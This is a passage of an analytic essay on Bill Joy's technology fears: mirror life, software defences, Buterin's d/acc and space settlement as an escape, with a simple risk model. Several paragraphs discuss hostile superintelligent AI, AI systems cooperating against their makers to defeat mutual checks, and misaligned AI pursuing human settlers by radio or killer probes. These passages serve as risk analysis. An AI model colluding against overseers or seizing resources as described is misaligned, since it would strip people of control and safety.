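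The scientists who would have created mirror life have so far held back. Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reported that Kate Adamala had worked towards mirror cells. Several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. A British government advice note, *Mirror life*, summarised a January 2025 roundtable that discussed the need to separate mirror components from anything able to replicate. The WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) noted that some scientists would draw the line earlier, at a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible.

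Ireland (2026) reported in July, in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, that no research group was known to be trying to make a mirror organism, although the European Union, the United States and China had funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. In November, Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) estimated in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, that mirror life could be created in 10 to 30 years.

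This is an encouraging but easy example of relinquishment. Mirror bacteria are hard to make, far off and of little commercial value, whereas Joy expected GNR to be cheap and profitable. The restraint is also largely voluntary. Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* argued that it must become durable policy, because it is hard to see how anyone could stop a sufficiently motivated attacker once the technology is feasible.

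### Computer viruses and AI-found flaws

Kurzweil's evidence that defences can keep up came from software. When computer viruses first appeared, people feared that they would destroy computer networks. An "immune system" of protective software developed in response, and Kurzweil wrote in 2000 that the damage from viruses was "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit of computers and networks. He cited no source for the figure. In his *Communications of the ACM* version of the argument and in his testimony to Congress, he said only that the damage was "a small fraction" of the benefit. He added in the testimony that the software industry had managed this without regulation or certification of practitioners.

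Joy had already objected in his essay that replication in a computer network is a nuisance that at worst disables a machine or takes down a network, whereas the new technologies could do substantial damage in the physical world (quoted in IT Jungle, 2006). Kurzweil thought this difference strengthened his own case. He argued that because computer viruses rarely kill, more people release them and society responds less urgently. He expected a far more intense response to something lethal.

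He was probably right about the effort, but software defence also worked because programmers learned from thousands of small failures, and owners could wipe an infected machine and restore their files. Nobody can restore a dead population, and after an extinction nobody would be left to learn from the failure. Kurzweil's percentage also measures average damage, which could stay very low for decades before a technology destroyed everything in a week.

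AI has since made software a harder test, because it can now find flaws faster than maintainers can repair them. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations a model that was unusually good at hacking, so that they could secure their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic said at the time that the great majority of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Some of them may have been reported only recently, but maintainers also have to check each flaw, write a repair and get users to install it.

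Kurzweil told Congress that Joy pictured future dangers released on an unprepared world, and argued that defences would grow along with them. Software defences have grown, and defenders have had early access to some of the best tools. But attackers can use the same tools to find flaws, and they need only one that works, while defenders have to repair many flaws on many machines. Similarly, mirror antibiotics would be easier to invent than to get everywhere they were needed.

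### Machines more intelligent than their makers

Kurzweil did not extend his optimism about shields to AI. He believed that a defence has to be more intelligent than the threat, so Kurzweil (2006) expected nanotechnology to protect people from engineered viruses, and intelligent technology to protect them from rogue nanotechnology. But if people faced a hostile intelligence greater than their own, he said, there was "really not much you can do about it". In *The Singularity Is Near* he had written that "no purely technical strategy" was workable against this danger.

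His fallback was to shape the machines' values. He expected AI to grow out of human civilisation and merge with human bodies and brains, so he thought the best protection was for that civilisation to practise the values he wanted AI to have, such as openness and democracy. He admitted that this was not foolproof.

This grants much of what Joy claimed about robotics. Kurzweil agrees that no shield will stop a superior machine that turns hostile. He does not agree that work on shields would be as dangerous as the threat, or that society should stop developing AI. Yet his own reasoning partly supports Joy's claim about the danger of shields. If the defence against rogue nanotechnology has to be more intelligent than the nanotechnology, building it advances AI towards the one danger for which Kurzweil has no shield. The defence might not need to be more intelligent than people, which would remove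 the problem, but Kurzweil did not say how intelligent it would have to be.

His principle may also be too strong. People could use several AI systems of similar ability to check one another, or restrict a system before it becomes more capable than they are. Both strategies depend on acting early, and the first fails if the systems share a fault or cooperate against their makers.

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, made the best-known recent case for putting defence first. He argued that people should deliberately speed up technologies that favour defenders over attackers, an approach he called d/acc, for defensive accelerationism. His examples included better air filtration, vaccines and software that programmers can mathematically prove correct. Unlike a broad ban, this approach needs no worldwide agreement, and such tools are useful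 even if the catastrophe never comes.

The main objection to Buterin is that there may not be enough time to build the defences, and he largely accepts it. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he wrote that if superintelligent AI could arrive within a few years, people would have to slow dangerous work as well as speed up defensive work. He favoured making those who use, deploy or develop AI legally liable for the harm it does. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, so that defenders could catch up.

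## Leaving Earth as an escape

Joy wrote only two short paragraphs about leaving Earth. He reported that "some serious people", whom he did not name, wanted to colonize the galaxy as quickly as possible with von Neumann probes. These self-replicating spacecraft are named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who described the first model of a machine that copies itself. A probe that reached a star system would build more probes from local materials and send them to other stars.

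Joy accepted that people would almost certainly have to leave Earth in about 5 billion years, or sooner if the Milky Way's collision with the Andromeda galaxy wrecked the solar system. But he wrote that the move might be necessary by the middle of this century if Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec were right about intelligent machines. Moravec expected robots to outcompete people for matter, energy and space, and eventually to succeed them.

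Joy did not explain how people would travel with the probes. The machines might build habitats and raise children there, or they might carry human minds as software. The second option would not have satisfied Joy, who doubted elsewhere in the essay that people would still be human after downloading themselves into machines.

### The people left behind

Joy's first objection was moral. He asked who would accept responsibility for the fate of those left behind, who would be most of humanity. In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, a line-by-line reply to the essay, Tihamer Toth-Fejel (2000) answered, "They are adults. They can take care of themselves."

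That is a poor answer, since many of the people left behind would be children and few of the adults could either leave or stop the danger. But Joy's question does not show that leaving is wrong. A few thousand settlers would not harm the billions who stay, unless the project takes money and attention away from protecting Earth or makes the people building dangerous technology more careless because they expect to escape. His objection is more useful as a reminder that a settlement might save the species while nearly everyone alive dies.

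Joy's second objection was that people might take their problems with them "or find, later, that they have followed us". Toth-Fejel agreed that the problems would follow, but he thought leaving could still be worthwhile. Many Americans had fled dictatorships and other powers too big to fight, and the New World had given them room to try a new form of government. Settlers among the stars could do the same, and people on Earth could copy whatever worked. The comparison also supports Joy, because European settlers brought smallpox, which killed huge numbers of Indigenous people.

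Toth-Fejel also quoted an argument by Chris Peterson of the Foresight Institute that no ship could outrun nanotechnology. Suppose a $100 billion ship leaves at 1 percent of the speed of light. If assemblers made every field of engineering improve as fast as computer chips, a $50 billion ship could leave 18 months later at twice the speed and catch up after another 18 months. By then the first ship would have covered less than 1 percent of the distance to the nearest star. Peterson's assumption about engineering is very generous, and the speed of new ships could not keep doubling for long before it approached the speed of light. The pursuers would also need a reason to follow. Even so, a head start of a few years would give little protection on a journey that takes centuries.

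### Whether there would be time

Joy mentioned Drexler's idea that assemblers could make spaceflight more accessible than crossing an ocean was in 2000. He did not argue that space travel is too slow or too expensive to save anyone, though his essay is easy to misread that way.

Joy's forecasts for assemblers and intelligent robots suggest a timing argument, though this is an inference. A space settlement can preserve humanity only if it can survive without Earth. On those forecasts, settlers would have had two or three decades to make one self-sufficient, and in 2000 nobody had a realistic way to do that.

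Michael Garrett made this argument about AI in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024). He agreed that settling several planets would spread the risk, but expected that building a self-sustaining civilisation beyond Earth would take many decades and possibly centuries. He wrote that AI can improve almost without physical constraints, while space travel is limited by energy, materials and the harshness of space.

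Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, is the best-known advocate of settling other planets to protect humanity. He has said he plans to put a million people on Mars by 2050 (Business Insider). More recently he has given priority to the Moon because a city there would be "much faster to complete" (Zimmerman, 2026, *Elon Musk's plans to colonize space launches this year*). In July 2026 Musk said he wanted to send the first cargo to the Moon and Mars by the end of the year, land people on Mars within five years, and have a self-sufficient city on the Moon within ten (TMTPost, *马斯克绘太空蓝图*). He hoped to take tens of thousands of people to the Moon in that time. He admitted this was an outrageous number when only about a dozen people had ever been there (Folk, 2026, *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*).

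As of early December 2026, nobody lives on the Moon or Mars. SpaceX's launch business lost $542 million in the company's first quarter after going public, according to Kovac in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*.

Even if Musk met his timetable, making the city self-sufficient would be the hard part. A lunar city that imports its medicines and computer chips would eventually die out if Earth could no longer supply them. It could still be useful in a lesser disaster, such as a plague, if the settlers had enough supplies to wait it out and then return. The Moon is also a less secure refuge than Mars because it is only a few days from Earth and a radio signal reaches it in just over a second.

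### An escape that needs replicators

The plan Joy described would require the technology he feared most. A von Neumann probe has to find raw materials in a natural environment, copy itself without supervision, and pass that ability on to its copies. A probe that treated an inhabited planet as raw material would cause a gray goo outbreak that could spread to other planets.

The safeguards that Kurzweil favoured for replicators on Earth would not work well for interstellar probes. The broadcast architecture needs a transmitter within reach, but a probe's request for instructions from even the nearest star would take more than four years to reach Earth, and the reply would take as long to return. The probe would therefore have to carry its own instructions. Kurzweil recognised this conflict, and in *The Singularity Is Near* he exempted probes that explore other planetary systems from the ban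 on replicating in a natural environment.

This exception might be reasonable if designers could make the probes reliable. Toth-Fejel thought self-replicating machines that could survive in the wild would be very hard to build, and noted that nobody had implemented von Neumann's model in half a century. He also believed a designer who could build such a machine could fairly easily prevent it from mutating. But preventing mutations would not stop somebody from deliberately building a dangerous probe.

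Marlow nevertheless considered leaving Earth a better option than his own superswarm. He wrote that the "surest path to survival" was immediate expansion to other worlds, which nanotechnology would make feasible. His escape therefore has the same problem as his swarm, since neither can exist before the technology that makes it necessary. Ordinary rockets don't depend on nanotechnology, but they would not take settlers to other stars in any useful time.

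### Shared and separate disasters

Whether dangers would follow the settlers matters so much because a second settlement helps only if it can survive what destroys the first. Let *c* be the chance of a disaster that reaches every settlement, including Earth. Let *r* be the chance that a settlement otherwise fails for reasons of its own, independently of the others. With *n* settlements, the chance of losing them all is

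*c* + (1 − *c*)*r*ⁿ.

The table uses *r* = 0.2. The numbers are only illustrative, and Earth counts as the first settlement.

| Settlements | Chance of losing all, *c* = 0 | Chance of losing all, *c* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 32% |
| 2 | 4% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 15% |

If no disaster can reach every settlement, adding a second settlement cuts the risk of losing them all from 20 percent to 4 percent. If there is also a 15 percent chance of a disaster that reaches them all, the second settlement cuts the risk from 32 percent to about 18 percent, which is still a large gain. But no number of settlements can bring the risk below 15 percent.

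The model overstates the durability of the early settlements by treating them as equal to Earth. If a Mars colony had a 90 percent chance of failing on its own, adding it would reduce the total risk only from 32 to about 30 percent. If it could not survive without supplies from Earth, it would not reduce the risk at all.

The case for settlement is stronger over long periods. A civilisation on one planet that faces a fixed chance of extinction each century will eventually die out. Wright and colleagues point out in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) that a civilisation can keep growing if it founds colonies faster than it loses them. They make an exception for the period when it can still destroy itself and all its colonies. This is the danger *c* represents, and Joy was worried about a time when people would have few colonies or none.

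An advocate quoted in Do the Math's *space case* (2025) called settlement "the ONLY mitigation for almost all existential risks" in the long run. This can be true only if almost all of those risks belong in *r*. Whether the dangers from Joy's three technologies belong there depends on how each could travel.

### What distance can stop

An accidental plague is the easiest of the three to contain. It needs a carrier, and the trip to Mars takes months, so most infected travelers would show symptoms on the way. Settlers who heard that people on Earth were dying could refuse to let a ship land. A murderer could try to evade this quarantine with a virus that causes no symptoms for a long time, or by sending the virus's genome to an accomplice who could build it on Mars. Kurzweil and Joy objected to publishing the 1918 flu genome because they were worried about that kind of information.

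Distance would also stop some kinds of gray goo. Replicators that feed on living matter would need a way to leave Earth, and they would have no food between the planets. Those that could live on sunlight and rock would be harder to contain, especially if they were designed to travel through space. The von Neumann probe is an example, so the technology people would use to escape into the galaxy would also make gray goo harder to get away from.

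A hostile machine intelligence is the hardest threat to escape by leaving Earth. Mars is between 54.6 million and 401 million kilometres away, so software sent by radio would arrive in 3 to 22 minutes. Demis Hassabis, who cofounded the AI company DeepMind, told Musk that his Mars plan would work only if superintelligent machines did not follow people there. According to Gizmodo, Musk had not thought of this, and he soon invested in DeepMind. The investor Peter Thiel later said that by 2024 Musk had come to believe that "the woke AI would follow you to Mars" (UnHerd, 2025).

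The machines might already be there when settlers arrive. A founding member of SpaceX told Zimmerman that robots would build the settlement first, with satellites supplying the computing power. Settlers who depend on intelligent machines for their air have not escaped Joy's third danger.

Matthew Rendall argued in a forum post, *Space settlement and the time of perils*, that settling space could help humanity survive even misaligned AI. The philosopher Toby Ord had written that this risk is almost completely correlated across planets. Rendall replied that a hostile program needs somebody to receive it. Some groups would settle other worlds precisely to get away from Earth, and they might cut off communication or use their own AI to block intruders. Humanity would survive if even a few of them succeeded.

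One commenter answered that an AI would not need a receiver, because sending an automated killer probe is much easier than sending a colony of people. Rendall doubted that a machine would bother to hunt down hermits at the edge of the solar system, but a machine that wanted all available matter for computing would have a reason to take their settlement even if it did not care about them. Rendall also suggested that some settlers might give up modern technology. Another commenter thought this unrealistic on a world where survival requires technology at least as advanced as today's. Rendall's argument works better for many scattered settlements in the distant future than for one or two in this century.

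### Whether settlement would add dangers

The model has so far held *c* fixed, but space settlement could change it. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argued that colonies in space would make humanity less safe. He wanted people to relinquish them for at least several centuries, but would keep scientific missions and satellites that help protect Earth. Deudney was applying relinquishment to space settlement, though Joy had offered it as the alternative to leaving Earth.

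Deudney feared wars between worlds and deliberate asteroid strikes. He also thought threats from space could weaken arms treaties and push Earth towards a totalitarian world government. In the longer term, settlers might evolve or engineer themselves into new species with little sympathy for humans. More settlements would also mean more groups inventing technologies with unforeseen dangers.

Al Globus, who favours settlement, replied in The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* that Deudney had not compared these dangers with those of staying on one planet. He also thought asteroids would make poor weapons. An attacker would have to steer one precisely, often years in advance, while a defender would only have to change its arrival time by a few minutes to make it miss Earth. Nuclear weapons are easier to hide and aim, and they already exist. Globus argued that independent settlements would turn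 many threats to humanity's existence, including gray goo, into terrible but survivable disasters, and that the survivors could repopulate Earth.

Globus makes the right comparison, and his point about asteroids weakens several of Deudney's scenarios. But he conceded that nobody could say whether settlement would make war more or less likely, and agreed that more settlements could create more unknown threats. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) supports Deudney on conflict. It warns that settlers around other stars would drift away from the home civilisation in ideology and technology, and judges the resulting risk of conflict greater than the astronomical risks they left to escape. One remedy it considers is for the whole civilisation to migrate together. That would answer Joy's question about the people left behind, but give up much of the protection of living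 far apart.

The model shows how much added danger would cancel the benefit of a second settlement. With *r* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.15, the settlement is worth having unless it raises *c* above about 29 percent. If *r* is only 0.02, because most of the danger is already shared, raising *c* from 15 to 17 percent makes settlement a net loss. Joy's fears about intelligent machines fit the second case better, so on his assumptions a small increase in *c* would prove Deudney right.

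Globus also suggested using space to isolate dangerous research on nanotechnology or genetic engineering. Researchers could work in a laboratory surrounded by thousands of kilometres of vacuum and destroy the whole facility if something went wrong. This could contain an accident without requiring anyone to abandon Earth, but it would not contain a design that somebody transmitted home or an AI with access to a radio.

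Space settlement could also make Joy's preferred remedy harder to enforce. Deudney believed that Earth would be unable to stop distant colonies from developing unfriendly AI, according to *summary of and thoughts on dark skies by daniel deudney*. Joy's inspectors would need months to reach Mars, and news of a forbidden project at even the nearest star would take more than four years to reach Earth.
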